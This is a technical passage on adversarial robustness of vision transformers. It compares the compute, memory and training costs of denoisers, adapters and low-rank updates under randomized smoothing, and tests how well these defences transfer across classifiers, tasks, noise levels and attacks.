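The amount of arithmetic a network needs depends on how many times it uses each weight as well as how many weights it has. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every pixel, and a ViT applies the same matrices to every patch vector. The small parameter counts alone therefore don't establish the savings in time and computation that Fu and Wang also infer from them.

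DnCNN keeps the image at full size throughout, so it uses each of its filter weights at all 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels:

556,416 × 50,176 ≈ 27.9 billion multiplications

The ViT-B/16 has far more weights but uses them at only 197 positions, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the extra classification vector. Each layer has about 7.08 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices. The total for one image is:

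- 12 × 7.08 million × 197 ≈ 16.7 billion for the attention and MLP matrices;
- 12 × 2 × 197² × 768 ≈ 0.7 billion for comparing and mixing the patch vectors;
- 196 × 768 × 768 ≈ 0.1 billion for the patch embedding.

This comes to about 17.6 billion, so running DnCNN in front of the ViT takes 2.6 times as much computation as running the ViT alone. The same method gives the extra computation each internal module requires.

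| Addition to a ViT-B/16 at 224 × 224 | Extra multiplications (billions) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 27.9 | 159% |
| 100 prompts per layer, processed like patches | 9.4 | 54% |
| 100 prompts per layer, with stored keys and values | 0.36 | 2% |
| Bottleneck adapters | 0.67 | 4% |
| Rank-2 updates, kept separate | 0.015 | 0.1% |
| Rank-2 updates, merged | 0 | 0% |

Prompts add substantial computation in a simple implementation because they lengthen the sequence from 197 vectors to 297, and every layer processes all of them. Much of this work is unnecessary because each layer gets its own fixed prompts, so the defender can compute their keys and values (the vectors that the attention block compares and mixes) once and store them. Using fewer prompts also reduces computation, and Fu and Wang found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little with as few as 10.

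A denoiser can add less computation than an adapter when it runs on small images. DnCNN uses 0.57 billion multiplications on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. If the defender then enlarges the cleaned image to 224 × 224 for the ViT, the denoiser adds 3% to the ViT's computation, slightly less than the bottleneck adapters do.

The amount of computation in the backbone also depends on image size. Jang and colleagues enlarge ImageNet pictures to 384 × 384 for their ViT-B/16, which increases the number of patches from 196 to 576. The network performs about 55 billion multiplications per image at this size, more than three times as many as with 196 patches, although its weight matrices stay the same size.

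For ImageNet, Deng and colleagues list 857 million parameters for a large ViT with a diffusion denoiser in front of it, including 552 million in the denoiser. They list 304.7 million for the large ViT with low-rank updates, including about 0.4 million in the updates. The first total is 2.8 times the second, but the difference in computation is probably larger, because a diffusion model for images uses many of its weights at thousands of positions.

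### Merging an update into the backbone

A low-rank update requires no extra computation at inference once the defender has added BA to the frozen matrix W₀, and the addition changes the outputs only by rounding error. Computing BA for all 24 matrices takes about 28 million multiplications, far fewer than are needed to classify a single image.

A bottleneck adapter has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so it can't be merged into the network's matrix before or after it and has to stay as a separate step. For example, an adapter that takes a single number h and returns h + max(0, h) turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged, but any matrix that doubles 1 must also double −1.

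The same test applies to front ends. A defender could merge the linear front end I + UVᵀ from the extra-layers argument into the patch embedding by computing W₀(I + UVᵀ) in advance. A denoiser such as DnCNN has nonlinear steps between its layers, so it can't be merged this way and has to run on every image.

Merging a rank-2 update saves only about 0.1% of the arithmetic. The saving in time may be larger, since a graphics card handles many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones. Merging matters more for bigger updates, but FullLoRA, the most robust version in the adversarial training tests, can't be merged because of its extra normalization step. FullLoRA uses about five million trained weights at 197 positions, which adds roughly 6% to the arithmetic of each pass.

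A merged model also can't switch between the original classifier and the robust one. A company that wants both must either store a second full copy, about 350 megabytes for a ViT-B/16 at 32-bit precision, or keep the update separate and accept a small amount of extra computation.

### Ten thousand noisy copies

Randomized smoothing repeats all this computation for every noisy copy of the image, so any extra computation per pass is multiplied by the number of copies. The arithmetic below is for one 224 × 224 image with 10,000 copies, the number that Jang et al. and Deng et al. use on ImageNet.

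| Model | Multiplications for 10,000 copies (trillions) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with merged low-rank updates | 176 |
| ViT-B/16 with bottleneck adapters | 182 |
| DnCNN and frozen ViT-B/16 | 455 |

Most of the computation comes from the vote. Even with merged updates, certifying one image takes 10,000 times as much computation as classifying it once. Adding DnCNN multiplies that by another 2.6.

A diffusion denoiser needs much more computation. Jang and colleagues report that processing 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image took about 4 minutes with eight RTX 3090 graphics cards running in parallel. They certified 1,000 images, which would take 22 GPU-days if the eight cards shared each image, or 2.8 GPU-days if each card worked on its own images. Training took 8.4 GPU-days on different cards, so testing the defence may have taken more computation than training it.

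*DiffSmooth* (2023) makes extra noisy copies after denoising and sends them only to the classifier, so the diffusion model doesn't have to run again for each copy. But it also tunes its BEiT classifier on noisy images for 30 epochs at each noise level, so setting it up takes more computation than putting a diffusion denoiser in front of a frozen classifier.

Fu and Wang's variant for closed models shows a trade-off between computation and the strength of the guarantee. It generates its added pattern with a frozen ViT-Base encoder and a small trained decoder. Their formula adds the noise after the pattern, so one run of this network serves all 10,000 copies. This order leaves a gap in the certificate. Closing it would require running the network on every copy, which would roughly double the total arithmetic.

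Queries may be the main expense for customers of a closed service. Salman and colleagues certified predictions from four commercial services and used only 100 copies per image to stay within budget. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most about 0.37 with 100 copies, compared with 0.80 with 10,000. Their denoiser ran on their own computers, so it added no queries.

### Three costs of training

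Training a layer involves three matrix products of about the same size. If the layer computes Wx, and u is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, they are:

- Wx, the forward pass;
- Wᵀu, which carries the gradient back to the layer's input;
- uxᵀ, which gives the gradient for the weights.

A frozen layer doesn't need the third product, the gradient for its weights, but it still needs the second, the gradient for its input, whenever there is something before it to train or attack. Full training therefore takes about as much computation per image as three forward passes, and training small adapters throughout the network takes about as much as two.

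Training a front end on reconstruction doesn't require running the backbone. Training it on labels, or on the backbone's own predictions, requires a forward pass through the backbone for every image and a backward pass to carry the gradient to the front end. Adversarial training also requires computing the attack. Each PGD step uses the gradient with respect to the image, so it takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, regardless of where the trained weights are.

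The next table shows the counts these rules give for a ViT-B/16, with DnCNN as the front end. The counts are in billions of multiplications per 224 × 224 training image.

| Trained weights | Pixel reconstruction | Label loss on noisy images | Label loss after ten PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN front end | 84 | 119 | 1,029 |
| Rank-2 updates | – | 35 | 386 |
| All backbone weights | – | 53 | 404 |

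Rank-2 updates save a third of the computation when training on noisy images but only about 4% in adversarial training. The PGD attack takes 20 of the 23 passes in full adversarial training, and training fewer weights doesn't reduce the computation the attack needs. Placing adapters only in the last few layers would save more on noisy images, because the backward pass could stop at the first adapter. It wouldn't reduce the computation for PGD, which always needs the gradient with respect to the image.

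Reconstruction training can also require a lot of computation. DnCNN works at full resolution, so training it on pixels takes more than twice as much arithmetic per image as training rank-2 updates through the whole ViT.

### Measured training times

Salman and colleagues measured how much longer denoiser training takes when it includes a classifier. On four V100 graphics cards, DnCNN took 6,320 seconds per ImageNet epoch when trained to reconstruct pixels. When trained to match a classifier's predictions, it took 6,500 seconds with a ResNet-18, 6,900 with a ResNet-34 and 7,620 with a ResNet-50. Even the ResNet-50 added only 21% to the training time, because most of the computation was in the denoiser.

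On CIFAR-10, the backbone made a bigger difference to training time. An epoch took 31 seconds with pixel reconstruction and 57 to 59 seconds with a ResNet-110 in the loss. The ResNet-110 has only 1.7 million weights, but its 110 layers must run one after another, which probably leaves much of the graphics card idle on such small images.

The number of epochs affected total training time more than the time per epoch did. Training the denoiser on pixel error for CIFAR-10 took 47 minutes on one GPU for 90 epochs, while training it from scratch on the classifier's predictions took 9.8 hours for 600 epochs. A defender has to repeat the training for each noise level.

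On ImageNet, 5 epochs of pixel training followed by 20 epochs with the ResNet-50 took about 51 hours on four GPUs. Jang and colleagues took about as long, also on four GPUs, to train low-rank updates behind a frozen diffusion denoiser. They used newer GPUs (RTX A6000s) and a larger classifier, so the match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the two approaches can require training compute of the same order of magnitude.

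The next table shows the training computation that Jang and colleagues list for ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The figure for the tuned denoiser comes from the original paper by Jeong and Shin, who may have used different hardware.

| Trained part | Trained parameters (millions) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, with a frozen ViT-B/16 | 552 | 32 |
| All weights of a ViT-B/16 behind a frozen denoiser | 87 | 11.2 |
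| Rank-4 updates and classification layer behind a frozen denoiser | 0.9 | 8.4 |

Low-rank updates cut the number of trained parameters by 99% but training time by only 25%. The time saving is below the one-third maximum calculated by counting matrix products, as expected, because both runs also had to denoise every training image. Jang and colleagues reduced computation on ImageNet by using two noisy copies per image and one attack step, compared with four copies and four steps on CIFAR-10.

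### Optimizer memory and activations

Small adapters do save memory. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every trained weight. At 4 bytes per number, these averages take up 0.69 gigabytes when training all the weights of a ViT-B/16 and 0.65 megabytes when training only the rank-2 updates. They take up 4.5 megabytes when training DnCNN and 4.4 gigabytes when tuning the 552-million-parameter diffusion model.

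Training also requires memory to store many of the activations, the values computed in the forward pass, for use in the backward pass. By a rough count, a ViT-B/16 with frozen matrices has to keep about 90 megabytes of activations per training image at 32-bit precision, mostly in its attention blocks and the nonlinear steps of its MLPs. A batch of 128 images would need about 11 gigabytes, so saving 0.69 gigabytes on the optimizer makes a modest difference. Recomputing some activations during the backward pass reduces this memory but adds computation.

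DnCNN needs even more memory per image, although its weights take up just over 2 megabytes. The outputs of its 16 hidden layers alone, each with 64 channels at 50,176 pixels, take up about 205 megabytes.

### Faster diffusion purifiers

Purifiers that run a diffusion model for many steps are the slowest front ends. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a light input filter, reports that DiffPure took 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on how much noise it added and removed, and about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory. The filter took 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 gigabytes. The classifier was a ResNet-50, whose 26 million weights would occupy about 0.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so the filter's memory figure apparently excludes the classifier. The claimed speed-up of 14,000 to 43,000 times may therefore apply only to the front ends, in which case the complete systems would differ by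 less.

Running time grows almost in proportion to the number of diffusion steps. *NADD* reports inference times on ImageNet of 1.2 seconds at timestep 10, 5.8 seconds at 50 and 24.7 seconds at 200. On CIFAR-10, the times are 0.5, 2.5 and 10.2 seconds. Stronger purification therefore takes longer, and it also removes more image detail.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that image resolution affects running time most. Its method first applies an anti-aliasing filter that needs little computation and, the paper reports, neutralizes a large share of adversarial images in under a second. It then uses diffusion for super-resolution instead of generating the image from scratch.

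Another way to save time is to train a model that needs fewer steps. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report purification in about 0.2 seconds per image, fast enough for five images a second. They start from a latent consistency model, a type of diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image and learns to jump from any noise level almost directly to the clean result. Their training works as follows:

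1. Compress a clean image and find a change to the compressed version that makes the classifier mislabel the decompressed picture.
2. Add random noise, together with a share of that change that depends on the noise level.
3. Train the model to recover the clean version, and to give consistent answers across noise levels.

Low-rank updates inside the diffusion model keep the number of trained weights down. Because these updates are adapters inside a front end, parameter counts that compare front ends with adapters don't fit the method well. Training needs gradients through the frozen classifier. The first step computes its attack through the decompressor and the classifier but not the purifier, so the method shares the weakness of earlier denoisers that trained on attacks against only part of the deployed model.

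At 0.2 seconds per image, purification is practical for many services that classify each image once. Smoothing would multiply that time by the number of noisy copies. If the copies were processed one at a time at the same speed, a vote over 100 would take 20 seconds, and a certificate based on 10,000 would take more than half an hour. Batching would shorten this considerably, but the purifier would still have to run on every copy. Merged low-rank updates would add no work per copy.

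## Tests of reuse across models, tasks and noise levels

Most denoisers need more computation per image than a low-rank update, but a defender may be able to train one denoiser and put it in front of many classifiers. A low-rank update is harder to reuse with another model because it corrects one particular set of weights. A defender might also want to reuse a denoiser or adapter for a new task, a new type of image, or a noise level or attack absent from its training.

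### What happens when the backbone changes

In the two-feature classifier used earlier, a front end that zeroes the second feature and the update (0, −10) both change the effective weights from (1, 10) to (1, 0). A second classifier with weights (1, −5) also labels the positive input (1, 0.1) correctly, with a score of 0.5. Adding the front end to this classifier again gives effective weights of (1, 0), which still label the input correctly. Applying the update instead gives (1, −15), which scores the input at −0.5 and mislabels it.

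The algebra for linear front ends shows why. On a backbone with first-layer weights W₀, the front end I + UVᵀ matches the update (W₀U)Vᵀ, which contains W₀. In front of a network with first-layer weights W₁, the front end has the effect of (W₁U)Vᵀ, but the old update still adds (W₀U)Vᵀ. The resulting first layers differ by

(W₁ − W₀)UVᵀ

This is small if one network is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other. Separately trained networks need not be so similar. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so two equally good networks can store the same feature in different units. If the layers have different widths, the update doesn't fit. The equivalence in the extra-layers argument therefore holds for only one backbone at a time.

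A front end can also become tied to one backbone, depending on its training signal. Training on pixel reconstruction moves its output toward the clean image, which should work with any classifier for that type of image. Training on classification loss moves the output toward whatever raises one classifier's score. Suppose a front end replaces the second feature with 0.3x₁, so that (1, 0.1) becomes (1, 0.3). The first classifier's score is then 4, compared with 1 if the front end zeroes the feature, so its loss is lower. But the second classifier's score is −0.5, and it mislabels the input. Pixel error is lower with zeroing, which changes the second feature by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

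### Denoisers trained on substitute classifiers

Salman and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for denoised smoothing by treating a classifier as closed and training the denoiser on other classifiers, called surrogates. On CIFAR-10, they used 14 surrogates of various architectures to defend a ResNet-110. On ImageNet, they defended a ResNet-50 with denoisers trained on a smaller ResNet. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

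| Classifiers used to train the denoiser | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 itself | 56 (72) | 41 (62) | 28 (62) | 19 (44) |
| CIFAR-10, surrogates | 45 (81) | 20 (68) | 15 (21) | 13 (21) |
| ImageNet, the ResNet-50 itself | 50 (67) | 33 (60) | 20 (60) | 14 (38) |
| ImageNet, surrogate | 48 (69) | 31 (56) | 19 (56) | 12 (34) |

The loss is one or two points on ImageNet, but it reaches 21 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. At larger radii on CIFAR-10, the surrogate-trained denoiser does little or no better than a classifier that gives every image the same label. Its certified accuracy is 13% at radius 1.0 and 10% at 1.5, compared with 10% at any radius for the constant classifier.

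The training method may explain much of the difference between the datasets. The ImageNet denoisers started from pixel reconstruction, and their surrogates were similar to the target. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers from scratch on the surrogates' predictions. These denoisers needed many surrogates to work well on the unseen ResNet-110, especially at high noise, while those that started from pixel reconstruction needed only one. At σ = 0.5 and small radii, a denoiser trained only to reconstruct pixels beat the one trained from scratch on predictions.

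They also put their ImageNet denoisers in front of four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Both pixel-trained and surrogate-trained denoisers certified more images than smoothing without a denoiser, and the surrogate-trained ones generally did best. Their advantage over the pixel-trained denoisers is uncertain, because the comparison used only 100 images and the best of three surrogate-trained denoisers for each service.

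*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) objects that choosing surrogates requires knowing the target's type and function. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022) avoids surrogates by estimating gradients from queries to the real target. An autoencoder makes this practical for images, which have too many pixel values for direct estimation. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, the method reached 54.87% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, compared with 19.16% for a simpler query-based version of denoised smoothing and 56% for Salman and colleagues, who had full access. However, the front end is fitted to one target, so a new target would need new queries and training.

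### Moving front ends trained on attacks

Liao and colleagues put a denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet and found that it worked almost as well as one guided by the ResNet, but against attacks that were designed without taking the denoiser into account. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) replicated the defence and measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet when the attack targeted the undefended classifier, but 0% when it targeted the denoiser and classifier together, as Athalye and Carlini also found. The transfer result therefore applies only to attackers who don't account for the denoiser. *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks* (2022) reports similar reuse between two segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, but again under black-box attacks.

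In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter test. They put an autoencoder in front of an ordinary frozen MNIST classifier and trained the autoencoder with PGD attacks on both networks together. Low-rank updates are therefore not the only additions to a non-robust classifier that have been fully adversarially trained. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD from 1.6% to 94.8%. Adversarial training of the whole classifier gave 97.2%, and the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues gave 1.3%.

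Li and colleagues then moved the autoencoder to classifiers with other architectures and attacked each new combination with full knowledge of both the autoencoder and the classifier. They report that the autoencoder transferred well, and that it transferred even better when trained with several classifiers at once. But MNIST is an unusually easy case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. A front end can undo a change of 0.3 by pushing each pixel to the nearer extreme, and any digit classifier should be able to read the result. They also didn't test a score-based attack such as Square, which had exposed gradient masking in the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues.

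*ADBM* (2024) tests whether a diffusion purifier can be reused across CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each training step uses a frozen Wide-ResNet to find a harmful change to an image, then trains the diffusion model to recover the clean image. When the purifier was reused with a smaller Wide-ResNet and a ViT, its robust accuracy stayed within about two points of purifiers trained for those classifiers.

Most of that robustness came from the original diffusion model, which had never been fitted to a classifier. With the Wide-ResNet used for training, the adversarially tuned purifier averaged 53.5% over three kinds of attack, and DiffPure, which lacks this tuning, averaged 49.1%. Only a small part of the purifier's robustness therefore depended on tuning that might fail to transfer.

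### New tasks and new kinds of image

A denoiser can serve a new task without retraining if the images stay similar. Liao and colleagues trained one on 750 ImageNet classes and found that it also defended images from the other 250, although they again used attacks that were not designed to get past the denoiser. Salman and colleagues tested their denoisers on commercial services that have their own lists of labels, and the denoisers still helped on ImageNet photographs.

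Internal adapters are easy to store and swap, but each new task needs its own. To make the model robust on every task, a cloud service like the one Houlsby and colleagues describe would have to train each customer's adapter on noisy or attacked images, usually with labels for that task.

A denoiser loses this advantage when the type of image changes. A denoiser trained on photographs might remove fine texture that matters in a medical scan, so the defender may need a new denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used separate diffusion models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though both datasets contain everyday photographs. The transfer tests described here change the classifier or the labels, but none uses a very different kind of image.

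### Low-rank updates as security patches

*Elytra* proposes training a new low-rank update for each newly discovered attack, much as software companies issue security patches. The researchers trained rank-16 updates for two traffic-sign classifiers, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer. Each classifier got a separate update for each of five attacks: PGD, its single-step version FGSM, AutoAttack, and square and circular stickers.

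The table shows the ViT's accuracy in per cent. In the merged versions, the researchers trained the updates separately and then combined them. In the sequential version, they trained each update with all the earlier ones in place.

| Updates in use | Clean | PGD | Square sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| PGD | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 97.0 |
| Square sticker | 99.0 | 75.8 | 98.5 | 75.4 |
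| PGD and square sticker, merged | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| All five, merged | 59.3 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| All five, trained in sequence | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

On the ViT, the PGD update also helped against AutoAttack, which contains versions of PGD, but the sticker update barely helped against either. Merging two updates kept most of the benefit of both, but merging all five cut clean accuracy by 38 points. *Elytra* attributes the drop to interference between updates.

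The way the researchers merged the updates may also have contributed. The paper's formula takes a weighted average, which should keep the total change moderate. If they instead added the updates at full strength, they would have applied any shared change several times. In the two-feature example, averaging five copies of the update (0, −10) gives the weights (1, 0), but adding them gives (1, −40), which mislabels the input (1, 0.1). The ViT results fit this explanation. Among the combinations of three, the one for PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack had 92.1% clean accuracy, while the others all had at least 96.7%. These three attacks are closely related, so their updates probably overlap the most.

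Training the updates in sequence avoids the collapse, and reversing the order made little difference. But each update is fitted to the backbone plus all the earlier updates, so removing one from the middle could stop the later ones from working. This makes the updates more like successive rounds of fine-tuning than separate patches.

These results are weak evidence of security. The training attacks targeted the network without its updates, and the test attacks apparently did too, so an attacker who runs PGD on the updated network might do much better. The attacks also seem weak, because the ordinary ViT kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a stated budget of 8/255, whereas the ordinary ViTs tested by Yuan and colleagues fell to 0% at that budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

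### Other noise levels

Deng and colleagues tested how well adapters for randomized smoothing work at noise levels they weren't trained on. They trained a rank-4 adapter for each of three levels, then combined them in an ensemble that sums the adapted features before the final classification layer. They also fine-tuned the ensemble on images with all three levels of noise. The table gives its ImageNet accuracy in per cent. Their paper labels this certified accuracy in the caption but classification accuracy in the text, and the numbers look like accuracy on noisy images.

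| Adapter | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at σ = 0.25 | 75.81 | 37.46 | 0.23 | 37.83 |
| Trained at σ = 0.5 | 55.65 | 65.45 | 0.21 | 40.44 |
| Trained at σ = 1.0 | 29.10 | 28.81 | 45.98 | 34.63 |
| One adapter trained at all three levels | 55.31 | 55.14 | 16.29 | 42.25 |
| Ensemble of three | 73.32 | 62.82 | 41.67 | 59.27 |

An adapter trained at σ = 0.25 or 0.5 is almost useless at σ = 1.0, where random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The ensemble does far better on average than any single adapter, but part of its lead over the adapter trained at all three levels may come from having three times as many adapters and an extra round of training.

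Deng and colleagues recommend the ensemble when the noise level is unknown. But in randomized smoothing, the defender adds the noise and so always knows its level. Loading the matching adapter for each level would give an average of 62.4%, three points higher than the ensemble. The ensemble would mainly save the defender from switching adapters.

The purpose-built denoisers of Salman and colleagues also need separate training for each noise level. A diffusion model takes the timestep as an input, which specifies the noise level, so one network can cover the whole range. Carlini and colleagues found that training on many levels improved accuracy at a given level, whereas the adapter got worse when trained on mixed noise. The timestep input and the diffusion model's much greater size may partly explain this difference. Giving an adapter the noise level as an input would be a useful experiment.

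### Unfamiliar attacks

The defender controls the noise level but not the attack, so they can't simply load an adapter that matches the attack. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that a purifier trained on PGD also worked well against CW, another standard attack, but it tests this only with an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

*ADBM* assumes the attacker has full knowledge. It trains its purifier only on ℓ∞ attacks but also tests it on ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the changes to an image) and ℓ2 attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for three defences that use the same classifier architecture.

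| Defence | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Diffusion purifier tuned on ℓ∞ attacks | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The adversarially trained classifier is much stronger against the attacks it was trained on and much weaker against the others. The purifiers' scores may be too high, because the tests used attacks averaged over random draws, which Yuezhang and Wei found weaker than attacks where the attacker knows the draw. Both purifiers were tested against the same attacks, though, and tuning on ℓ∞ attacks improved robustness to all three kinds.

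### Does a closer fit make reuse harder?

The more a front end depends on the details of one backbone, the less we should expect it to work with another. The CIFAR-10 surrogate tests support this, since denoisers trained entirely on classifier predictions needed more surrogates than those first trained on a pixel loss. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues removed the pixel loss from joint adversarial training, the denoiser's performance suffered mainly with other classifiers.

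Zhou and colleagues also moved their full denoiser to three ResNet-18s that were already robust, where it lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 1.8 points. A second version, trained while the classifier's weights were also changing, stayed within one point of the classifiers' accuracy without a denoiser. This smaller change is weak evidence of better transfer, because a front end that did nothing would leave accuracy unchanged, and neither version had clearly added robustness before the move.

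Other results suggest that a denoiser can suit one classifier and still work with others. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a denoiser on one ResNet improved its results with another. *ADBM* suggests that its purifier transfers because adversarial changes often fool several classifiers. If so, learning to remove them for one classifier would help the others. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion denoiser, which was trained without a classifier, gave a ResNet-110 higher certified accuracy than the older denoisers fitted to that architecture.

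The conflict may be strongest for small denoisers. A small network can't restore every detail of an image, so it benefits more from focusing on the details that one classifier uses. One could test this by training denoisers of several sizes in front of an ordinary ViT, varying the weight of the pixel loss, and then moving each denoiser to unrelated backbones. Each new combination of denoiser and backbone would need its own attacks on the full model.
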